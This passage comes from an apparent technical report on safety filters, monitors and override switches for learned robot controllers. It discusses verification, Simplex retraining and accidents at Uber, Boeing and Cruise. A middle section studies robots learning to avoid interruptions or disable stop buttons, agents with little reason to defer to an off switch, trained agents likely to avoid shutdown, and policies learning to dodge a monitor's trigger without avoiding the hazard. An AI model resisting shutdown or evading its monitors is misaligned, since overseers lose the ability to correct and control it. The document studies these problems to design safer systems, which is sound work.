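Training alone removed most of the failures. Keeping the filter on cut the remaining failure rate from about 7% to 1%. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the policy trained with both methods still scored 99.0% with the filter on, while the policy trained only with the penalty dropped to 87.6% without a filter. The simulation favoured the filter by giving it the exact positions of the robot and every obstacle.

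Real robots have to estimate those positions, and Yang and colleagues consider the estimation errors a good reason to leave the filter off. They trained a humanoid, the Unitree G1, with both methods and ran it without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when told to walk into them, and it climbed 0.3 m steps where a policy without the safety training stumbled. These demonstrations don't establish a failure rate. *HULK* (2026), which also removes the filter from a humanoid after training, acknowledges that the resulting policy doesn't inherit the filter's ideal guarantee.

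A test on a larger humanoid, the Unitree H1, supported keeping the filter. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) used a walking policy whose training runs could end early, losing future reward, whenever it broke a limit. On the real robot, the policy broke limits 10.04 times a second on its own and 0.80 times a second with an outside filter.

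On the real machine, about nine of the ten violations per second broke limits on joint position and motor torque, which the training had covered. The filter removed all of these. The remaining 0.80 per second broke joint speed limits, which the training had not covered. Most of the original violations were of torque limits, so a simple clamp on torque would probably have achieved much of the improvement. In simulation, the policy broke its trained limits only 3.14 times a second, so the training lost much of its effect on the real machine.

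In a simulated test with a robot arm, a policy trained for safety did better than an outside filter. *SafeDojo* (2026) compares its method with baselines that start from the same vision-language-action model, including SafeVLA and AEGIS, the outside filter from *VLSA* (2025). SafeDojo trains its policy inside a second network that predicts video of the outcome of each action, and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier according to the predicted contacts. On average, its policy completed tasks without a collision at least 8.25 percentage points more often than any baseline.

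This measure requires the robot to finish the task, so a filter gets no credit for safely stopping the arm in front of an obstacle. SafeDojo's result therefore doesn't establish that its policy collided less often than the filtered one. The result does support training as a way to complete tasks around obstacles, especially since filters of this kind need precise geometry and a calibrated camera. When the obstacles were in places the training hadn't covered, SafeDojo's policy was only competitive with the best baseline that learned without a predictive model.

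A policy also has to train on failures, or on good predictions of them, to learn to avoid them. Oh and colleagues counted violations during training on two simulated driving tasks, with five training runs for each method. There were no violations with a filter that checked whether the car could still stop. A standard constrained method had the most violations on one task and the second most on the other. Developers can accept such violations in simulation, but hardly in a real warehouse.

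### What formal verification can prove

Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Formal verification proves that a network's output meets a condition for every input in a stated range. Take a tiny network that sets a robot's braking from its distance d to a shelf:

braking = 2 − 2 × max(0, d − 0.8).

Neural networks commonly use the function max(0, x), called a ReLU. For any d from 0 to 1 m, d − 0.8 is between −0.8 and 0.2, so the ReLU's output is between 0 and 0.2. The braking is therefore at least 1.6 m/s². These two steps cover every distance in the range, which a finite set of tests cannot do.

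In a larger network, the calculated ranges widen from layer to layer until they are too wide to prove anything useful. The verification program then splits the problem into cases, based on whether each ReLU outputs zero or passes its input on. Once this is fixed for every ReLU, the network is a linear formula. With 300 ReLUs there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations, so the program has to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

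The best-known example, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft called ACAS Xu, has networks of this size. Its developers had calculated the best advice for each encounter and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to prove that most of these networks would never advise "clear of conflict" within a specified range of encounters where the other aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. They also found an input that made one network break a different rule. Random testing could easily have missed that input.

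Verification has since become a field with its own annual contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes eight teams running their tools on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems, using hardware of equal cost. For image networks, the tools typically prove that small changes to the pixels of a given picture don't change the network's answer. Leading tools can now handle some networks with millions of weights, but OpenVLA, the model SafeDojo builds on, has about seven billion.

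Verification is hard for large networks, and it also requires engineers to describe each situation as ranges of input values. They can do this for "another aircraft is ahead and approaching", using distance, angle and speed, but not for "a person is in the picture", where the inputs are pixel values. A proof about one command also does not show where a series of commands will take the robot, unless engineers combine it with a model of the robot's motion. Verification is therefore most useful for small networks with a few measured inputs, such as a pressure-vessel controller. After retraining such a network, the developer can run the same proof again instead of collecting thousands of new test demands.

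### Where training has the advantage

A trained policy can act before any limit is close. The safety filter in the earlier shelf example slows the robot as it approaches, but it doesn't plan another route. A policy trained on the whole trip can choose another aisle, so the filter doesn't have to slow the robot and the scanner doesn't have to stop it. Developers can also train a policy directly to need fewer interventions. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a policy that must keep the number of failsafe interventions below a limit. The failsafe remains in place, so a mistake in training leads to more interruptions, not directly to an accident.

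Training can also use information that the finished robot won't have. Yang and colleagues' humanoid walked on stairs without a terrain sensor. In simulation, where the position of each step was available, the policy was penalised when a foot came too close to a step's edge. The policy learned to lift the robot's feet using only measurements of the robot's own joints and movement. A filter outside the policy would have needed the position of the next step, which the robot couldn't measure.

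SafeVLA's hazards are similar in that a laser scanner can't recognise a fragile object or record that a chair stood behind the robot ten seconds ago. SafeVLA reduced violations involving out-of-view obstacles from 3.73 per run with ordinary training to 1.09, and those involving fragile collections from 0.25 to 0.025. Without a trained response, there is often no realistic automatic protection against hazards like these.

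### Unfamiliar conditions, retraining and shared faults

SafeVLA remained partly safe when its surroundings changed. In the object search, new colours, lighting and materials raised its cost from 1.85 to between 2.5 and 3.2. That is well below the 12.4 of the policy trained only for the task, and Zhang and colleagues reasonably regard it as robust. But it exceeds the limit of 2.3 that SafeVLA had met in training. When the robot also had to pick up the object, new colours alone raised the cost to 15.3, from a baseline that the paper gives as 8.08 in one place and 8.98 in another.

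SafeVLA also tested its policy under five new safety rules that a language model had suggested, including rules about walls, doors and falling objects. The policy's cost under these rules was 0.53 per run, against 11.14 for the policy trained only for the task. This is not strong evidence that the policy had learned caution in general, because the original rules already caught at least 95% of the violations that the new ones flagged, so the test contained few new hazards.

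Changing a safety limit that was trained into the policy requires retraining, even when nothing has gone wrong. If a warehouse lowers its speed limit near people from 1 to 0.7 m/s, a technician can change one number in an outside filter and retest the filter. A developer who relies on training has to change the costs, retrain the policy and check what else has changed in its behavior. The multiplier doesn't guarantee that the new policy will meet its budget, either. In one comparison in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, one to three of the three training runs for each version of the method ended over budget.

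With all of these training methods, stopping still depends on the same network that drives, just as a language model's trained refusal of a dangerous request depends on the same weights as its other answers. Formal verification doesn't solve this. A proof that the network brakes for every image in some range doesn't help if a dirty lens leaves the person out of the image.

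## How does being overridden change what a policy learns?

An external override works whatever the policy's weights are, but the weights can still come to depend on the override. If developers leave it on during training, some of the policy's mistakes never have their usual consequences, and the policy learns under those conditions.

Suppose a warehouse robot loses 1 point for every second a trip takes and 100 points for hitting a shelf. Without an override, it hits shelves early in training and learns from the penalties to brake. With a Simplex monitor that always brakes in time, it never hits a shelf, so it never receives the 100-point penalty. The quickest way to reach a shelf is then to drive at full speed until the monitor takes over, and the robot may finish training without having learned to brake.

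Such a robot is safe while the monitor works. But it now relies on the monitor to intervene on nearly every approach to a shelf, which removes much of the protection the override was supposed to add.

### Training with and without an override

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues tested how often this dependence develops. They trained 880 policies, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm and override. One task was to keep a pendulum upright. The other two were to dock a spacecraft, in two or three dimensions, under a speed limit that tightened as the craft approached its target. The overrides were Simplex monitors and safety filters.

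The researchers trained policies with two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns from commands the current policy has just chosen, while soft actor-critic (SAC) also reuses stored experience from earlier versions of the policy. They tested each finished policy 100 times with the override on and again with it off.

The experiments also varied what the training program recorded when the override stepped in: the network's own command, that command with a penalty, or the override's command. The table gives the results for two-dimensional docking with PPO and a Simplex monitor that used a predefined safe region.

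| Training | Docked, override on | Docked, override off | Steps that broke a speed limit, override off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No override, penalty for breaking limits | 67% | 68% | 1.1 of 759 |
| Override, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Override, penalty for each intervention | 88% | 89% | 1.2 of 703 |
| Override, its command recorded | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

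The policy trained with an unpenalised override docked almost as well with the override off, but it exceeded the speed limit in two-thirds of its steps. Policies trained with neither an override nor a penalty exceeded it in half of theirs, so the override had probably not made the policy much more likely to speed. The override kept the spacecraft within its limits during training, but it was the penalty that taught policies to stay within them.

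The penalty didn't always prevent dependence. When the monitor instead simulated the backup's recovery at every step, policies trained without a penalty docked in 92% of runs with the override on and 34% with it off. With the penalty, the rates were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, the penalised policies did about equally well either way, at 89% and 92%. Results also varied with the random seed, so training runs with the same settings could differ in whether the policy needed its override. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence forms "sometimes" and is more common with PPO than with SAC. That comparison is weak for docking, though, because the reward was designed with PPO in mind and SAC rarely docked.

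Some developers accept dependence on the override as part of the design. The controllers in *Learning When to Act* (2026) choose both what to command and how long to wait before the next command. On three simulated machines, the average wait was 1.3 to 1.8 times as long with the override and its penalty as without them. Longer waits reduce communication, but if the policy relies on the override to make them safe, the override can't be removed later.

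### The Neural Simplex Architecture

The original Simplex design left the backup in control after a switch until a person re-enabled the main controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use that time to retrain the network:

1. The monitor rejects a command, and the backup takes over.
2. The network keeps proposing commands, which the machine doesn't carry out.
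3. A simulation works out what each proposed command would have done one step later.
4. The training program updates the weights, with a large penalty for any command from which the backup could not have recovered.
5. The monitor returns control once the machine is far enough from danger, or once a longer simulation shows that the network won't trigger another switch soon.

They penalise the network's own command instead of training on the backup's because of a test on a simulated pendulum. After a million training steps, policies trained on the backup's commands made an unrecoverable mistake in all 1,000 test runs, on average within about the first 15 of 500 steps, while policies trained with penalties made none. A policy trained only on the corrected command gets no information about what was wrong with its own. Hamilton and colleagues' docking policies failed in the same way, although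 their SAC policies learned to balance a pendulum from corrected commands without trouble.

The later paper *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) favors retraining on the backup's commands because this needs no simulation. This approach may work better for a network that already has a large pool of its own experience, which the paper's design also reuses.

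Phan and colleagues tried the full system on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among twelve round obstacles. When the rover was moving at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the monitor switched to the backup controller if the next command would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m, and switched back when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away. The gap between these distances kept the two controllers from swapping back and forth. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 updates to the network. They then tested the old and new networks from the same 1,000 starting points, ending a run whenever the monitor would have intervened.

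| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed the backup | 100 | 79 | 8 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 970 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, probably because they concentrated on the places where the network had gone wrong. However, the obstacles stayed in the same positions throughout, so the rover's improvement was measured only on a familiar layout.

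The second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. A controller can't take back an excessive dose, and the backup can only turn the pump off, so the monitor has to reject a dangerous dose before the pump delivers it. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the first network, and it needed the backup in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it needed the backup in none of the test runs.

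Since the starting network was so poor, that comparison doesn't show how much a good controller would gain. During retraining, the backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The weights change only while the backup is in control, so those 9,600 runs all tested the same network. By the 3/n rule, that network would need the backup in at most about 0.03% of runs, as long as the patients resembled the simulated one.

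Retraining during operation leaves the Simplex proof intact, but earlier test results no longer count for any hazard that the monitor doesn't cover.

### When a policy learns to avoid the trigger

A penalty for each intervention teaches a policy to avoid interventions. That makes it safer only if avoiding the intervention also means avoiding the hazard. Omron's scanner, for example, doesn't stop a robot that is turning on the spot, even if there is an obstacle in its path. If developers penalise a warehouse policy for protective stops, it receives no penalty for turning into someone's legs, and it may learn to turn on the spot more often in busy aisles. The reward therefore needs a separate penalty for contact, which a simulator can measure without the scanner.

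People also stop robots for reasons unrelated to any mistake. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching boxes is more valuable, but it often rains, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot may learn from these interruptions to stay inside, even though its owner still wants it to fetch boxes. If it could disable the stop button, it might learn to do that instead.

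Whether the robot learns this depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from carrying out command a in state s. After each step, they move that estimate towards the reward r just received plus the estimated value of the next state s′:

| Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|
| Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₓ Q(s′, x)] | Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ Q(s′, a′)] |

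Here α sets the size of the change, and γ again discounts later rewards. The algorithms differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the best command x available in the next state, even if the robot doesn't carry it out. Sarsa uses a′, the command the robot carries out next, which an interruption can force.

A two-state example from Orseau and Armstrong's proof fits the warehouse. Sorting inside earns 0.9 per step, and working outside earns 1. An interruption forces an outside robot to go in, which earns 0. With γ at 0.5 and interruptions in half of the outside steps, the estimates for a robot that is now inside settle at these values:

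| Algorithm | Go outside | Stay inside | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2.00 | 1.90 | Outside |
| Sarsa | 1.63 | 1.80 | Inside |

With Q-learning, being outside is worth 2, because the best command there is to carry on working. With Sarsa, it is worth only 1.27, because half of the next commands are forced returns. Sarsa learns to stay inside once interruptions affect more than about 22% of the outside steps. Orseau and Armstrong's small correction is to choose the next action, a′, in Sarsa's update from the robot's own policy instead of using the forced command.

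Q-learning is unbiased only if the training program records the interruption as a command to go in. If the program instead records "carry on working", followed by no reward and a robot that is suddenly inside, Q-learning attributes the lost reward to the work, and its estimate for going outside drops to the same 1.63. Hamilton and colleagues' training runs that recorded the network's own command had the same mismatch between command and outcome.

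### Conditions for safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's proof assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, with bounded rewards and a learning rate α that shrinks suitably over time. The robot must also try every action in every state infinitely often. If a person always interrupts it at the warehouse door, it never gets to work outside and so can't learn what reward that would bring.

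Their solution is to let some interruptions fail. The chance that pressing the button works has to start below 1 and approach 1 over time. Under one schedule they allow, a button press has no effect with probability 1/log t at step t, which is still about 7% after a million steps. A shutdown function with that failure probability would only be good enough for SIL 1. A smaller constant in the formula reduces failures but also slows exploration. Developers can avoid the problem by training in simulation, or by letting the policy settle before they add the button, but neither helps a robot that has to keep learning while in use.

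The proof covers learning that converges on the best policy for the uninterrupted task. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether it extends to policy search, which adjusts a policy's weights directly. PPO is a policy search method, so the proof does not cover many of the robot policies that developers now train. A safely interruptible robot also behaves as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it won't put down a heavy box before a nightly 2 a.m. shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong expect scheduled stops to need a different solution.

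### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from affecting what a robot learns. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a robot that learns from them. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can bypass the off switch and act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

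Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +3 to the human with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Switching itself off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth

0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.0.

A human who knows the true value allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The robot gains 0.8 by leaving the switch alone because the human's decision provides information the robot lacks.

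Now let the human make the wrong decision with probability e. Deferring is then worth

1.8(1 − e) − 0.8e = 1.8 − 2.6e,

which is more than 1.0 only while e is below about 0.31. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Acting | Deferring | Deferring wins if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 | 1.8 − 2.6e | 0.31 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.4 − 2.8e | 0.14 |
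| 95% | 2.75 | 2.85 − 2.95e | 0.034 |
| 99% | 2.95 | 2.97 − 2.99e | 0.007 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a slightly more favorable model of the human, in which errors become rarer as the stakes rise, but the same pattern holds. A robot that is certain of the action's value defers only to a human who never errs. Not deferring can be right, as in their example of a self-driving car that shouldn't give an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

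These beliefs are the robot's own, so a robot that is 99% sure a harmful action is right has little reason to respect an off switch, even though that is when the switch is most needed. Designers can't solve this by making every robot very uncertain, because the robots would then choose badly when left alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss from choosing badly grows with the number of actions available.

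In *The Off-Switch Game*, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the value of its action. If the robot could learn this value elsewhere, it might disable the switch first, investigate, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem in a standard form for games with incomplete information, in which chance first picks the action's value and only the human sees it.

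### Training for neutrality about shutdown

Other researchers have tried to make an agent indifferent to its off switch. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an early attempt by Nate Soares and others in 2015 produced, at best, an agent that had no preference between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem that shows why indifference is hard to avoid as a goal. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains, the theorem assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and doesn't care for its own sake whether anyone has tampered with the shutdown button. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

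Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on would do harm, so an agent that cares about people's wishes may comply, like the robot in the off-switch game. This objection works only if training has produced an agent that cares about people's wishes, and the switch is there partly in case training has failed to do that.

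*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers situations not covered in training. It takes any reward function under which shutting down is best and swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting. If the agent cares enough about the future, shutting down is no longer best. Both functions fit the training data equally well. If training is equally likely to produce either, and there are many states the agent can keep revisiting, the agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption that the two are equally likely, because networks apply what they have learned to similar situations. That seems right for a robot given a familiar stop command in a new aisle, but it is less reassuring for situations that resemble nothing in training.

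Thornley's own proposal is an agent with preferences only between runs of the same length. It would try to do well in a short run and in a long one, but wouldn't prefer the long run to the short one, so it would have no reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents towards this in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the run longer. They scored neutrality as

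−Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l),

where L is the length of the run. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores 0.47. A separate usefulness score compares the coins collected with the most that anyone could collect in a run of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad's main criticism is that neutral agents collect less reward. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long one offers 9. An ordinary agent makes the run longer and collects 9, while a neutral agent picks each length half the time and averages 5. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because each collects every coin available in the run length it gets. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. With two lengths, a neutral agent loses at most half of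 the coins, but with more lengths it can lose a larger share. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely the agent is to resist shutdown otherwise, and there is little evidence about that outside tests of language models.

### What an outside switch still needs from the policy

A relay that cuts motor power depends very little on the warehouse policy, because the policy can't close the relay by commanding a speed. For the relay to work, the policy doesn't need to be neutral about shutdown or uncertain about its goals.

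The scanner needs more checking than the relay behind it, because a policy that drives in a new way can make the scanner's zones inadequate. Developers can test for this by running each new version in simulation with the override off and counting both collisions and the stops the scanner would have triggered. If those stops fall after retraining but collisions don't, the policy has probably learned to avoid triggering the scanner.

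A policy's cooperation matters most when its commands can reach the switch, for example when it can edit the settings that hold a limit. None of the methods for training cooperation is reliable enough to replace a barrier. The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite environment and unlimited exploration, the off-switch game assumes that the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants is accurate, and Cullen and colleagues have shown neutrality only in grid worlds. Designers should therefore first remove the policy's access to the switch, and rely on training only for any routes to it that they can't close.

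## When does an outside override fail or cause harm?

Keeping an override out of the learned policy's reach protects it from the policy, but doesn't ensure that it acts at the right moment. The override can miss a hazard. It can also create one, because a device that can overrule a controller can usually cause an accident too.

### A simple monitor may not recognise the hazard

Omron's scanner protects people without identifying them. It measures the distance to whatever is in front of the robot, and an unnecessary stop for a pallet does little harm. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, contrast this kind of robot with a self-driving car. The car's emergency brake should stop it for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle, and a laser's distance reading can't distinguish the two. If the brake treated every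 object as a pedestrian, the car could hardly drive. A camera image contains the information needed to tell them apart, but nobody can write a short rule that identifies a pedestrian from pixel values, so developers train networks to do it.

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that a monitor should be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive, but that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car can't be all three. A verifiable monitor is small enough for engineers to prove it correct or test it exhaustively. A tolerant monitor intervenes only when the controller's command is dangerous. A sensitive monitor prevents accidents across a wide range of ordinary conditions.

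Their example is snow. Suppose a monitor brakes when the share of the laser's points that come from inside the stopping distance exceeds a threshold. If a motorcycle accounts for 8% of the points and heavy snow on an empty road for 15% (both figures are hypothetical), a monitor set to brake for the motorcycle will also brake for the snow.

| Monitor brakes above | Motorcycle ahead, clear air | Empty road, heavy snow |
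|---|---|---|
| 5% | Brakes | Brakes needlessly |
| 10% | Misses the motorcycle | Brakes needlessly |
| 20% | Misses the motorcycle | Drives on |

No threshold handles both cases. A program that recognises snowflakes would help, but engineers would have to verify it too. Simple monitors can still be worth having. Many ordinary cars have a radar-based emergency brake that sometimes acts too late to prevent a crash. Jackson and colleagues object only to treating such a brake as sufficient.

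The monitor could instead have its own learned perception. Ferreira and colleagues review dozens of methods for detecting a network's mistakes. One popular method runs the network several times with random parts switched off and treats disagreement between the results as a warning, but the repeated runs may take too long for a moving car. Another compares the network's output with a second sensor, which can catch errors about distance and shape but not about what an object is. The published experiments conflict, and when Ferreira and others tested several methods that had done well in their original papers, the results were unsatisfactory.

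A learned monitor also lacks much of what makes a separate monitor useful. Engineers can't test it exhaustively, and it may make mistakes in the same situations as the controller. If neither network's training data included people pushing bicycles at night, both may miss the same person.

### Certified Control: the controller supplies the evidence

Jackson and colleagues propose to leave the difficult perception in the controller and make it justify each command. They rely on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a completed sudoku. The controller gathers evidence that its command is safe, in what they call a certificate, and a small monitor checks it. For a car that wants to continue along its lane in snow, the design works like this:

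1. The laser scanner measures the distance to many points and adds a cryptographic signature, so that the controller can't alter the readings.
2. The controller discards the points that it takes for snowflakes and sends the rest to the monitor with its command.
3. The monitor checks that every remaining point lies beyond the car's stopping distance.
4. It also checks that the points cover the lane from edge to edge, with no gap wider than a set limit.
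5. If the certificate passes, the monitor lets the command through. If not, it blocks the command or substitutes a safer one.

The fourth step is the most important. A laser beam that reaches a point 40 m away has crossed 40 m of empty space. If neighbouring beams are never more than 0.3 m apart, any object larger than that in both width and height must block at least one of them, and the blocked beam would have returned a shorter distance. This is true regardless of how the controller chose its points. Discarding the points from snowflakes leaves small, scattered holes, so the certificate still passes. If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and discards its points, the hole is too large and the monitor rejects the certificate.

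Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches, and the monitor responded correctly. They didn't implement the signatures in this version, and they give no failure rate. The monitor has 32 lines of code, short enough for a proof by hand, while the controller has 2,162. Two general-purpose software libraries account for 2,064 of the controller's lines, so the comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. On a real car, however, the controller's learned perception would be far larger.

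The method stops working when a short program can't check the evidence. A laser certificate shows that nothing above a certain size is in the way, but it can't show what an object is, so it may not distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock. The beams also spread apart with distance. The scanner on the model car has sixteen rows of beams, 2 degrees apart, so the rows are 0.35 m apart at 10 m and 1.4 m apart at 40 m. At 40 m, a person lying on the road could fit between two rows.

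Certificates for painted lane lines were less reliable. The monitor caught several errors by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, but it also rejected correct lines when the paint had faded or queuing cars hid it. Sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line, so Jackson and colleagues added laser points to show that each line lay on the ground. The monitor then depended on the controller's estimate of where the ground was.

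A network that maps images directly to commands produces no such evidence. The Idealworks warehouse policy, for example, would need a second perception system just to produce certificates.

A certificate also describes only the present, so it can show that the lane is empty but not that a pedestrian on the kerb will stay there. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding rules about crossing traffic, which would require evidence about how other road users are moving. A bug in the controller can also invalidate the certificate when the road is clear, and the monitor then stops the car unnecessarily. Jackson and colleagues concede that this becomes a problem when stopping is itself dangerous.

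### Uber in Tempe: the controller switched off the brake

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's sensors and driving computer. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from the car's recordings.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Uber's software |
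|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected the woman and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Labelled her a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Labelled her "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
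| 0.02 | 39 mph | Disengaged when the operator turned the wheel |

Each time the software gave the woman a new label, it discarded the record of her movement, so it never predicted her path correctly. One check in Ferreira and colleagues' survey flags objects whose detection flickers from frame to frame. A similar check on labels might have raised an alarm about four seconds before the impact, but it would probably also raise many false alarms.

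Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried about false alarms. Its limits on braking mattered at least as much as the pause. The car was about 22 m from the woman when the pause began. Uber's software allowed braking to increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so even without the pause, the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. Braking that hard, after a delay of 0.2 seconds, would have reduced the impact speed to about 14 mph.

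The Volvo also had a factory emergency brake with its own radar and camera, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's computer drove. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The factory brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the real brake might have done worse, but it would very likely still have done better than Uber's system, which hardly braked.

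The two companies chose this arrangement because both radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. The NTSB criticized Uber for removing a layer of protection without replacing everything that layer did. The remaining protection was the operator, who looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and got no alert when the pause began.

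The main fault was that switching on the controller disabled the device that could have overridden it. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's brake available during computer control, so the technical conflict could evidently be solved.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor against two pilots

On the 737 MAX, an automatic function called MCAS had too much authority. Boeing added it because the aircraft's engines, which were larger and further forward than on earlier 737s, tended to raise the nose when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail, but it read the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

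On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor feeding MCAS read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the motor that moves the tail, but they couldn't correct the tail's position by hand at high speed. When they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

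Boeing had increased the program's power during development. An early version could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees and needed two separate signals to act. The final version could move it by 2.5 degrees using readings from one sensor, and could then do so again. US investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests of an unintended activation had not included the false sensor reading or the alarms it would cause.

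In 2020 the Federal Aviation Administration approved a redesign that compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now acts only once per event, and pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column. Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which one is wrong, but the comparison is enough here because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. A reactor trip has to keep working when two sensors disagree, so it needs a third to identify the faulty one.

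Sensing and authority were both at fault. The case complicates the usual advice for learned controllers, which is that a policy must not be able to switch off its own override. If no person is on board either, nothing can counteract an override that acts on a false reading, so its sensors have to be better than those of a function that pilots can switch off.

### When stopping is not safe

The overrides in Tempe and on the 737 MAX each had one fixed action. For some machines, no single action is safe in every situation. Ferreira and colleagues find that systems that depend on visual perception usually respond to a detected error by returning control to a person or braking hard. A person may take too long to react, and braking hard can be dangerous on a motorway.

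Suppose a self-driving car stops in its lane just beyond a bend, and the driver behind first sees it from 80 m away. That driver is travelling at 30 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s², so needs 120 m to stop. The second car hits the first at about 22 m/s, or 49 mph.

Pulling onto the hard shoulder would be better, but the car would have to find the shoulder and check that it is empty. That requires perception, so the backup controller may be as hard to verify as the learned policy.

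### Cruise in San Francisco: moving after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph.

An engineering review for Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after that kind of crash. Pulling over is often sensible, since a car that stays in its lane after a minor scrape blocks traffic and may cause another collision. But it is safe only if nobody is under or against the car, and the software had lost track of the woman. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software to keep them stationary after similar collisions. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi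 readiness during crises* (2026) reports that regulators revoked Cruise's permit and that the company eventually stopped operating.

The main fault was the choice of safe state, which resulted from poor sensing. Staying stopped would have been safer, but the robotaxi moved again without human approval. A robotaxi could wait for a person after any contact it can't clearly identify, as Omron's robots do after an emergency stop. Someone would then have to be available to release it, however many cars were waiting.

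### Waymo in San Francisco: one rule for a whole fleet

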